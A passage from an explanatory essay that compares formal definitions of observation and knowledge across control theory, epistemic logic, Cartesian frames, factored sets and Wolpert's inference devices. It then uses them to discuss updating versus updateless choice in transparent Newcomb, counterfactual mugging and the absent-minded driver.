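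Neither approach includes what the observer does with what it learns. In Wolpert's model, nothing has to depend on the answer. An agent that correctly answers "yes, it is raining" and leaves its umbrella at home infers the weather just as well as one that takes the umbrella. The model also leaves out how the device comes to have a particular setup. Saying that somebody "can" set it up a certain way means only that it has that setup in some history.

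Gonda and colleagues state that the choice of interactions and the purposeful use of information lie outside their model. Something in the world can still depend on the measurement record, since the pointer's position could shift a third particle just as the particle's position shifted the pointer. But the observer can't use its record to choose its next interaction, because this runs into the same difficulty as choosing when to measure. For example, the model can't describe an agent that looks out of the window only when it has heard thunder.

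The theory leaves open why one part of a physical system should count as its record and another should not. The use of information might also help to settle this. Gonda and colleagues suggest that records may be the variables whose values are stable and easy to copy. They also suggest that evolution may favour systems whose records reliably guide their later behaviour, which could help to explain why observers have suitable ready states.

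## Which definitions imply which, and under what conditions?

The definitions agree when an agent receives a signal it can't influence, remembers it, and then makes one free choice. When one of these conditions fails, an agent can know a fact without observing it in a Cartesian frame, or observe it without knowing it. Published comparisons mostly relate two theories at a time. The proof below covers four definitions and doesn't come from any of those comparisons.

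### A setting in which the definitions agree

Suppose the weather is snow, rain or sun, and an agent looks at it through frosted glass. The glass looks dark in snow or rain and bright in sun. The agent then carries an umbrella or leaves it at home. The agent can tell whether it is sunny but not whether it is snowing.

More generally, let the environment be in one of finitely many states, and let the agent's signal depend only on that state. The agent remembers the signal and chooses one of at least two acts. Its policy can be any function from signals to acts, and a possible world consists of the environment's state and the act. Let *S* be an event about the environment that holds in some of its states and fails in others. Then four conditions are equivalent:

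- The signals determine *S*, which means that no signal occurs both in a state where *S* holds and in a state where it fails.
- The agent always knows whether *S* holds once it has the signal.
- *S* is observable in the frame whose rows are the policies and whose columns are the environment's states.
- The agent observes the partition into *S* and not-*S* in a factored set. The factors are the environment's state and, for each signal, the act the agent would choose after it. *W*, which captures what the agent cares about, contains the environment's state and the act the agent actually performs.

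The first two conditions are equivalent because the agent's local state is its signal. The agent knows whether *S* holds exactly when *S* has the same truth value in every state that produces that signal.

Next, suppose the signals determine *S*, and take any two policies *a*₀ and *a*₁. The agent can follow *a*₀ after the signals that occur with *S* and *a*₁ after all the others. No signal occurs both when *S* holds and when it fails, so this policy matches *a*₀ where *S* holds and *a*₁ where *S* fails. *S* is therefore observable in the frame.

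Now suppose some signal occurs both in a state where *S* holds and in a state where it fails. Let *a*₀ always choose one act and *a*₁ always choose another. No policy can copy *a*₀ where *S* holds and *a*₁ where it fails, because it would have to choose different acts after the same signal. At the frosted window, for example, the agent cannot follow a policy of carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it at home in snow.

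In the factored set, the policy depends only on the factors for acts and *S* depends only on the environment, so the two are orthogonal. If the signals determine *S*, we can divide the policy into two fragments, one with the choices for signals that occur with *S* and the other with the remaining choices. The first fragment has no effect on *W* when *S* fails, and the second has no effect on *W* when *S* holds. Together they make up the policy, so the agent observes the partition.

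If some signal occurs both with *S* and without it, the choice for that signal affects *W* in both cases. The fragment for *S* must be orthogonal to *W* where *S* fails, so it can't depend on this choice when *S* fails. Every policy can occur whether or not *S* holds, so the fragment can't depend on the choice at all. The same argument applies to the fragment for not-*S*. Together the fragments don't determine what the agent does after the signal, so they don't make up the whole policy, and the agent doesn't observe the partition.

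The other definitions also agree in this setting. If every state of the environment has positive probability, the agent's belief in *S* after the signal is always 0 or 1 exactly when the signals determine *S*. Under Lin and Wonham's definition, the instruction to perform one act if *S* holds and another if it fails is observable exactly when the signals determine *S*. For Wolpert's inference devices, suppose the agent can consider any question in any state of the environment, and its answer can be any function of the question and the signal. Then some such function lets it infer whether *S* holds exactly when the signals determine *S*, because for a fixed question, the answer depends only on the signal.

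### A lamp the agent switches and then sees

The proof assumes that the agent's choice affects neither its signal nor the event. A control theory model that Hans Witsenhausen introduced in 1971 makes a similar assumption explicit. The model puts chance events and all the agents' actions into one product space (*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, 2021). Each agent has an "information field", which in a finite model amounts to a partition of that space, and the agent must act the same way throughout each part. For finite sets and many infinite ones, this is equivalent to giving each agent a signal, according to *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018). *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) adds "absence of self-information", which means that an agent's information can't depend on its own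 decision.

An agent that switches a lamp on or off and then looks at it doesn't meet this condition if we treat the whole episode as one decision. In control theory, the lamp is observable because the output shows its state. In epistemic logic, the agent knows whether the lamp is on because the agent's local state differs between the two cases. But the Cartesian frame has two rows and one column, and that column contains both a world with the lamp on and a world with it off, so the lamp is controllable but not observable. In a factored set, the agent's choice and the lamp's state are the same partition, so they aren't orthogonal and the agent doesn't observe the lamp.

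In Wolpert's theory, the agent infers the lamp's state, since it can correctly answer questions about it. However, Wolpert points out that a device that controls a fact can have contradictory "physical knowledge" of it over a set of histories. The agent can make "yes" the correct answer to either "is the lamp on?" or "is the lamp off?", so over the set of all histories it knows both that the lamp is on and that it is off, although both are never true in the same history. The contradiction disappears if we consider only sets in which the lamp's state is the same in every history.

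In a voting example from van der Hoek and colleagues, a voter sees her preference but can't choose it, and she both chooses and sees her vote. In their logic, she knows both her preference and her vote. In a frame, she has four policies: vote truthfully, lie, always vote yes, and always vote no. There she observes her preference but not her vote.

The definitions agree more closely when the choices are separated in time. Suppose that after switching the lamp, the agent either reads or goes to sleep. In Witsenhausen's model, we can assign the two decisions to different agents, and the second agent's information can include what the first one did. *A Universal Dynamic Program* calls problems of this kind dynamic.

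Garrabrant suggested that his weaker definition for frames, which externalizes the event first, might fit intuition better. It has a similar effect here. The original frame has one column and four rows, one for each combination of a lamp setting and a later act. Externalizing the lamp produces a frame in which the lamp is observable. This frame has two columns, one for each setting, and four rows, one for each rule that assigns a later act to each setting.

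The weaker definition doesn't test whether the agent can see the lamp. If we move the lamp to another room, the original frame stays the same, so the result does too. The result also stays the same if the agent forgets how it set the switch, because each row of the frame is a whole plan, such as "switch the lamp on, then read". The definition fits intuition well for agents that see or remember what they have done, but it can't tell us which agents those are.

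### Breaking the other links

Without the assumption about memory, an agent may no longer know what she learned from her signals, like the traveller who forgot her platform. If she forgets it before she chooses where to go, her choice can't depend on it either. If she forgets it only after boarding the train, her platform is still observable in a frame that covers her choice, because a frame doesn't require her to remember anything once she has no choices left.

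An agent's choice can also depend on a fact the agent never learns. Suppose an agent stays in bed with the curtain drawn and leaves a note for an assistant who can see the weather. The note can tell the assistant to put the umbrella out always, never, only in rain or only in sun. This gives the same frame as the agent at the open window, with four rows and two columns, so the agent in bed observes rain. But it receives no signal about the weather, and its local state is the same in rain and sun, so it doesn't know whether it is raining. The agent in bed has four options that lead to different results, unlike a bystander with one option, who trivially observes everything in a frame.

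One could reply that the assistant is part of the agent. The agent's signals and record then include the assistant's, so all the definitions agree again. For an embedded agent, the physics doesn't determine whether to draw the boundary this way. The frame leaves this boundary unspecified, so it can't be used to distinguish an agent that looks for itself from one that has an assistant look.

The proof also assumed that the agent can follow every policy. Suppose a machine sees the weather and has a lever with two settings. One setting makes it put out an umbrella only in rain, and the other only in sun. The machine's signals determine the weather, its local state tracks the weather, and its behaviour depends on the weather under either setting. But rain isn't observable in the machine's frame, because that would require an option that matches the first setting in rain and the second in sun.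 Such an option would always put out the umbrella, and neither setting does this.

The same machine infers the weather in Wolpert's sense. If putting out the umbrella counts as "yes", the first setting correctly answers "is it raining?" and the second correctly answers "is it sunny?". The machine can't observe rain in the frame because it lacks the two policies that ignore the weather, but it can answer these questions without them.

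Whether the definitions agree also depends on how the theorist describes the agent. Including traces of the agent's thinking in the worlds can make the weather unobservable in the frame, and treating its whole policy as one factor can make the weather unobservable in the factored set. Neither choice changes the agent's signals or its record.

### The cases side by side

The table covers cases in which the definitions differ. For the umbrella agent at its open window, every entry would be "yes".

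| Definition | A lamp the agent switches and then sees | Weather the agent saw but forgot before choosing | Weather that only the assistant sees | Weather for the machine with two settings | Weather for a bystander whose state never varies | The agent's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signals determine it (Kalman) | yes | yes | no | yes | no | can't express |
| The agent knows it (epistemic logic) | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
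| The agent is certain of it (POMDP) | yes | can't express | no | yes | no | yes |
| The agent observes it (Cartesian frame) | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The agent observes it (factored set) | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The device infers it (Wolpert) | yes | no | no | yes | can't express | no |

In the last column, the agent knows its own answer in epistemic logic because its local state contains the answer once the agent has given it. But no device can infer its own answer. In a frame, the agent's options change the answer, so some column of the frame contains both answers.

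Kalman's theory can't express this case because the observer is outside the system, so the observer's answer isn't part of the state. The standard POMDP can't express forgetting because its agent never loses its belief. The bystander isn't an inference device, since a device must give each of its two answers in at least one history.

The bystander observes the weather in a factored set because it has only one option. Its partition therefore has one part and an empty history, which makes it orthogonal to everything. The rows for frames and factored sets match in all six cases, but the two theories can still give different results, as they do for the spotted window.

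### Published translations

Existing translations mostly connect definitions that concern the same part of the process, such as two ways of describing what an agent's signals or state reveal. For example, Cui and colleagues express fault diagnosis by listing every pair of a normal state and a faulty one. The supervisor can tell whether there is a fault exactly when its state estimate, the set of states that its observations leave possible, never includes both states of a listed pair. If the list instead pairs every state where *S* holds with every state where it fails, the same condition means that the supervisor knows whether *S* holds. Cui and colleagues also warn that knowledge defined on the whole sequence of observations may require infinite memory, which is one reason they use the state estimate.

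Van der Hoek and colleagues relate their logic to interpreted systems, and treat sight and control in parallel. Two worlds look the same to an agent if they agree on everything it sees. An agent can change one world into another if they agree on everything it doesn't control. The logic allows both to apply to the lamp, whose two worlds differ in what the agent sees and can be changed into each other by the agent.

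Wolpert compares physical knowledge with the five rules of S5. Whatever a device knows about a quantity is true, provided that the quantity has a fixed value over the set of histories. A version of positive introspection also holds. But a device need not know what is true in every possible history. Wolpert leaves open how to define negative introspection for devices. His claim that negative introspection can't hold when knowledge is defined by events is wrong for partitions. The worlds in which an agent doesn't know an event form a union of whole parts of the partition, so in each of those worlds the agent knows that it doesn't know the event.

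Other translations concern choices. Garrabrant extends the correspondence between frames and two-factor factored sets to some agents that are part of a larger agent. The model then has three factors. One factor represents the smaller agent, and a pair of factors represents the larger agent, or the whole team. The fragments in the agreement proof work in a similar way.

In Witsenhausen's model, an agent's information determines which policies it can follow. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) translates this model into Judea Pearl's causal graphs. Pearl represents an intervention by setting a variable from outside, while the translation represents it by changing what information the variable's value can depend on. The order of causes is fixed in a causal graph, but in Witsenhausen's model the agents' information determines whether such an order exists. For example,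 there is no order if two agents each act on what the other does, because neither can go first.

### One concept or several?

The agreement proof works because it links the fact to a signal, the signal to a record, and the record to a choice. The control theory definition concerns the signal, the epistemic logic definition concerns the record, and the frames definition concerns the choice. If a link is broken, the definitions disagree, and how they disagree depends on which link it is. The proof therefore need not mean that the definitions all analyse one concept and differ only in unusual cases.

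Neither knowledge nor observability in a frame implies the other, because knowledge concerns what the agent's memory depends on, while observability concerns what its choice can depend on. In the lamp example, the agent's memory depends on whether the lamp is on, but its choice of how to set the lamp can't depend on how the lamp is set. An epistemic logician and a frame theorist can accept both statements without changing their definitions. In the example of the note to the assistant, the umbrella's position can depend on the weather even though the agent's memory doesn't.

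Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A theory built on acts in this sense can describe what an agent can do in response to a fact, but it does not separately represent what the agent has learned.

A definition closer to ordinary speech can require several links at once. For example, we could say an agent observes a fact if it knows the fact and its remaining choices can depend on that fact. By this definition, the agent observes that the lamp is on if it has switched the lamp on and looked at it but still has to decide whether to read, while the agent in bed doesn't observe the weather.

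Some of the definitions conflict, though. Frames and factored sets both define what an agent's choice can depend on, but they give different results in the spotted window example. Epistemic logic and Wolpert's physical knowledge both define knowledge, but they give different results for the user of a rain gauge that sometimes sticks at "no".

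## When does the choice of definition change what the agent should do?

An agent that learns a fact usually then acts as if the fact were certain. This is safe when the agent observes the fact in the sense of Cartesian frames or factored sets, but it can be a mistake when the agent merely knows it. In two decision theory puzzles that depend on this difference, an agent that treats what it merely knows as certain ends up with much less money on average. In a third puzzle, about a driver who forgets where he is, it is hard even to say what the driver has learned.

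### Updating and updateless choice

An updating agent discards the possible worlds that contradict what it has learned and picks the act that does best in those that remain. An updateless agent keeps all the worlds, weights them by the probabilities it started with, and picks the policy with the best average result. It then follows that policy in whatever situation it faces.

Suppose rain has probability 0.3, carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 10. An updating agent at the open window carries the umbrella if it sees rain and leaves it at home if it sees sun. An updateless agent compares the average utility loss of the four policies, which is 1 for always carrying, 3 for never carrying, 0.3 for carrying only in rain, and 3.7 for carrying only in sun. It chooses to carry only in rain, so it behaves like the updating agent.

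The two methods always agree about an event *S* that is observable in a frame, provided that the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the columns. By the lemma on columns, each column lies wholly inside or wholly outside *S*. If *u* gives the value of each world, the expected value of an option *a* is therefore a sum of two parts:

Σ *P*(*e*) *u*(*a*·*e*) over the columns inside *S* + Σ *P*(*e*) *u*(*a*·*e*) over the columns outside *S*

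Let *a*₀ be the option that maximizes the first part and *a*₁ the option that maximizes the second. Because *S* is observable, the agent has a conditional policy that combines the two and so maximizes both parts. An agent that learns *S* and updates considers only the first part, and it loses nothing by ignoring the second.

If *S* isn't observable, the agent may have to trade off how well it does where *S* holds against how well it does where *S* fails. Suppose that, on average, one option is better than another by *g* where *S* holds and worse by *h* where *S* fails. An updating agent that has learned *S* picks the first option. If the choice doesn't affect *S* itself, an updateless agent picks the first option only when *P*(*S*) × *g* is greater than *P*(not *S*) × *h*. An approximate observation is therefore good enough when the choice's effect outside *S* is so small or improbable that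 the agent can ignore it.

### A box the agent can see into

Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has two transparent boxes. In the version described in Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, box A contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 into box B if it predicted that the agent would take only B after seeing B full, and otherwise has left B empty. The agent looks at the boxes and takes either B alone or both.

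In the original Newcomb problem B is opaque, so the agent has only two policies. As *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, an agent that can see the contents has four. If the predictor is always right, they lead to these results:

| Choice if B is full | Choice if B is empty | What the agent finds in B | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
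| Only B | Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Only B | Nothing | $0 |
| Both | Both | Nothing | $1,000 |

An updating agent that saw a full box would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An updateless agent compares the rows of the table, picks one of the first two and gets $1,000,000. A few mistakes by the predictor make little difference. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000, while an agent with the policy in the second row expects about $990,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also gives the $11,000 figure.

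*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares three agents in this problem. Carl follows causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and Eve follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. If they see a full box, both update on it. Carl reasons that his choice can't change what is already in the box, and Eve reasons that leaving box A behind can't be good news about a box she can already see. Both would take the two boxes, so neither ever finds B full. Fiona doesn't update on what she sees. She considers what would follow if her decision procedure output "take only B" on seeing a full box, and one consequence is that the predictor fills the box.

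The agent can tell from its signals whether B is full, and its record contains the answer. But its policy determines the contents. With a perfect predictor, the frame has only one column, which includes worlds where B is full and worlds where it is empty, so the column test fails. For the same reason, the agent fails the first of Garrabrant's two conditions for factored sets. So an agent that treats the full box as given takes for granted something it controls.

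The agent's policy also affects what it can infer from a full box. Arbital describes an agent that has until evening to choose, and decides that if it sees B full, it will leave the other box behind only if the stock market rises that day. If the predictor can foresee the market, a full box in the morning shows that prices will rise, and the agent can buy shares before they do. The halting rule of the robot on the track similarly affected what the robot could infer from its sensor readings.

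The predictor's rule has to refer to what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The predictor could not follow a simpler rule, to fill B exactly when the agent will in fact take only B, if the agent had the policy in the third row. That agent would take both boxes if B were full and only B if it were empty. The bit program had no implementation for the same reason.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the problem as equivalent to a more lifelike one, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he knows he is safe whether he pays or not. If he would update on this and keep his money, the driver predicts that and leaves him in the desert.

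### A coin that has already landed

In the next puzzle, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent has no influence over the fact it learns. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin, tells the agent that it landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Nesov asks whether the agent should pay, given that the two will never meet again.

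| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent discards the heads worlds, sees that paying would lose it $100, and refuses. An updateless agent pays because it still counts the heads worlds, where a policy of paying gains a hundred times as much as it loses in the tails worlds. Refusing would be the better policy only if the coin landed heads less than about 1% of the time.

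The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and nothing it does could have changed that. The frame has one column for heads and one for tails, so it passes the column test. But observing tails also requires an option that matches "pay" on heads and "refuse" on tails. That option's row would contain $10,000 for heads and $0 for tails. No such row exists because the predictor pays only agents that would pay on tails. In the factored set, the agent's choice is orthogonal to the coin but still affects its money when the coin lands heads, so the second condition fails.

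The updating agent behaves as though it could refuse on tails without changing what happens on heads, and refusing would be right if it could.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game without a supernatural predictor. A player draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to an opponent who reasons well about her. The opponent then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, the opponent will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, the opponent can only say ½, and she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore has to hide low cards to keep high cards secret, even though hiding a low card makes her worse off at that moment.

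### The driver who forgets

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) presents the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, which involves no predictor. A man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore can't carry out a plan to pass the first exit and take the second, but he can choose at random each time he reaches an exit.

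If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his average payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This is largest when *p* = ⅔, which gives him 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. With this plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five arrivals are at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein accordingly give him a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit. If he continues with probability *p* from here on, he expects

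3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This expected payoff is largest when *p* = ⅓. He expects 1.8 from the new rule and only 1.6 from his plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would come to an exit.

If he follows the new rule at every exit, however, his average payoff falls to 1. He would also reach the second exit on only one trip in three, so the belief that led him to the new rule would no longer be correct. If he keeps adjusting, he can settle only on continuing with probability 4/9, because no other rule is best given the beliefs it produces. That rule gives him an average payoff of about 1.19.

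If each possible world is a complete trip, "I am at the first exit" isn't an event, because a trip that continues past the first exit includes moments at both exits. "I come to an exit" is an event, but it holds in every world, so a driver who updates only by discarding worlds discards none and keeps his plan. The conflict with his plan comes from his belief about where he is within a trip. Whether he reaches the second exit is an event, but his policy affects it, just as the agent's policy affects the contents of the transparent box. Piccione and Rubinstein make a related point about Savage's decision theory, which assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the act. Being at the second exit depends on what the driver did at the first.

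Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. Their argument, as *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) restates it, is that the driver can't choose at both exits at once, because he will forget that he departed from his plan. At an exit he should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, and decide only what to do now. Suppose he continues with probability ⅔ at the other exit:

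- If he exits now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues now, he expects 3/5 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their paper, and prove that every optimal plan passes this kind of test when the agent's information forms a partition. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample in which the information doesn't form a partition, and also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than an agent with less.

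A plan can pass the test without being optimal. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. The payoff is 1,000 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 for one of each. If the agent expects to go left the other time, its best choice now is left, so always going left passes the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses an example of this kind to show that such a plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes. In *The Absent Minded Driver*, Wei Dai points this out and asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and follow it, as an updateless agent would.

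Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, also doubt that the reply is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the other exit. They seem right. The calculation shows that a driver who already trusts his plan can keep it, but assuming that his other choice stays fixed is no more obvious than assuming that both choices change together.

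### Should the agent update anyway?

Defenders of updating can answer the driver's case, because the trouble depends on how he forms his beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects the case to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give heads a probability of ⅓, while "halfers" say that she has learned nothing new and keep ½. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only if he counts as thirders do. A halfer gives each complete trip the same probability at an exit as he did in the bar. If he also treats his choice as a choice for both exits, the expected payoff is still 4*p* − 3*p*², and he continues with probability ⅔.

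*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs a thirder's beliefs with causal decision theory and a halfer's with evidential decision theory. The best plan passes the test under both pairings. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) adds that if all the player's decision points look alike, as the driver's do, only the best plans pass the evidential test.

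Counting arrivals is also the right method for some decisions. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two exits. Before the trip, the chance that the car will pass both is ¼. At an exit, the passenger can't tell which one it is, and his probability that the car will pass both rises to ⅓. Suppose he is offered a $30 ticket at each exit that pays $100 if the car passes both. He should refuse the ticket before the trip, but buying one at every exit he reaches gains him $5 on average. The higher probability works for these bets because he can place one at each exit, whereas the driver gets a single payoff for the whole trip.

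Updating agents do worse on average in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging whichever way they count. Their defenders question whether this shows anything about rationality. According to Arbital, causal and evidential decision theorists can say that the predictor has chosen to penalise rational behaviour. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry. Its proof that some decision theories earn more than others assumes that the theory an agent follows affects the payoff only through the act. A predictor that reads an agent's policy and pays accordingly breaks this assumption, so the agents' winnings may partly reflect which policies the predictor rewards rather than how well the agents choose.

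Another objection is that an updateless agent's response to a predictor depends on how likely it once thought other predictors were, even after it has learned which one it faces. In the discussion of Nesov's puzzle, a reader imagines a second predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If an agent initially expects to meet the second predictor with probability *q* and the first with probability 1 − *q*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*. Refusing is better once *q* exceeds about 0.33. Another reader asks why anyone should rely on an old probability when a better one is available.

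Demski and Garrabrant argue that updateless choice makes sense only if an earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might face, which an embedded agent can't do because it is smaller than its world. Meulemans and colleagues base their embedded agent on a version of evidential decision theory that conditions on the history so far and the next action. They mention policy-based alternatives but don't adopt them. If their agent is certain that the coin landed tails and nothing later depends on its answer, it has no reason to pay the $100.

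In defense of updatelessness, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent that chooses policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, while an updating agent can't always act as the best policy requires. Updating agents themselves have reason to want this freedom. For example, a causal decision theorist who learns that a blackmailer is about to steal its source code would pay to bind itself to refuse blackmail, whereas an updateless agent can refuse without binding itself.

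For choosing a whole policy to make a difference, the agent also has to evaluate the policies by the probabilities it had before conditioning on what it sees. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that an agent that conditions first and then selects a policy will usually do the same as if it had selected an act.

In one variant of the mugging, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that pays after both results ends with $9,900 either way, and one that refuses after both ends with nothing, so the case for paying doesn't depend on averaging across the results. An updating agent still refuses, because it regards what it would have done after the other result as settled.

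This is a good argument for someone designing an agent or making a rule for herself in advance, since every possible result favours the rule of paying. It is weaker for an agent that has already seen tails in Nesov's original puzzle and cares only about worlds that are still possible. Such an agent has made no arithmetic error and can consistently say that the $4,950 was the value of a gamble that is over.

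### Matching the definition to the task

Most decisions involve no predictors, but the choice of definition can still lead to mistakes.

An engineer deciding where to put sensors in a plant should use Kalman's definition, because it tests whether the readings determine the state. If nobody has installed any controls yet, the operator has only one option and so, in the frame sense, already observes everything about the plant. The engineer might then conclude that it needs no sensors. If she instead applies the logicians' definition to the sensor's current reading, she might make the opposite mistake and buy a speedometer for a cart whose position she already tracks. Kalman's test doesn't show whether anything stores the readings, so she has to check that separately.

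When several controllers share a task, it matters which of them has the information. Suppose one operator can see only a tank's pressure and another only its temperature, and the second must open a vent exactly when both are high. Their combined readings show whether to open the vent, so a test that pools them detects no problem. But when the temperature is high, the second operator can't tell whether the pressure is too. The logicians' definition, applied to each operator separately, shows that the second needs a message from the first.

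A message can let its recipient act on an observation without containing it. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can see a battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the officer in charge of the artillery. He can still tell the artillery officer whether to fire, so the artillery officer's action depends on a position he never knows. The frame definition is better for asking what the two can do as a team, because requiring each officer to know the position would rule out an arrangement that works. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention Isbell's older interpretation of imperfect recall, in which the decision maker is an organisation that gives simple instructions to many agents with the same interests. If we treat the driver at each of the two exits as a separate clerk, with both clerks following the same instruction sheet, it is natural to choose the probability of ⅔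 before either clerk starts work.

An agent that plans with noisy signals needs a belief state. If the tiger agent could open a door only when it knew the door was safe, it would listen for ever and lose 1 each time. But noise alone doesn't make updating and updateless choice differ. The agent doesn't observe the tiger's position in the frame sense, but it can observe what it hears if the model's worlds include the sounds. If it maximises expected reward with fixed starting probabilities, the plan that was best at the start is still best after each sound.

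What the agent should do can change if it guards against the worst case. Suppose it hears one sound, which is right 85% of the time, and must name the side the tiger is on. Before listening, its best rule is to name the side it hears, since it will then be wrong only 15% of the time wherever the tiger is. After the sound, the tiger could still be on either side. If the agent now reconsiders the worst case, naming the side it heard would be certain to be wrong if the tiger is on the other side, while tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so it ignores the sound and tosses the coin. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) studies conflicts between the rule a statistician chooses before seeing the data and the one she prefers afterwards, and looks for criteria that select "credible" rules, which she has no reason to abandon whatever the data show. This matters most when nobody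 can hold her to the original rule.

Wolpert's definition is the most suitable for a system that reports on itself, because it treats the report as part of the world. In epistemic logic, a machine always knows its own local state, so a designer relying on that definition might assume that the machine can report any fact about that state. Suppose an alarm panel has a lamp that is meant to light up when the panel loses power, but the lamp runs on the same supply. It will be dark exactly when it should be lit. The designer can instead keep the lamp lit while the panel has power, so that it goes dark when the power fails. The report is then correct in both cases, but somebody outside the panel has to notice that the lamp has gone out.
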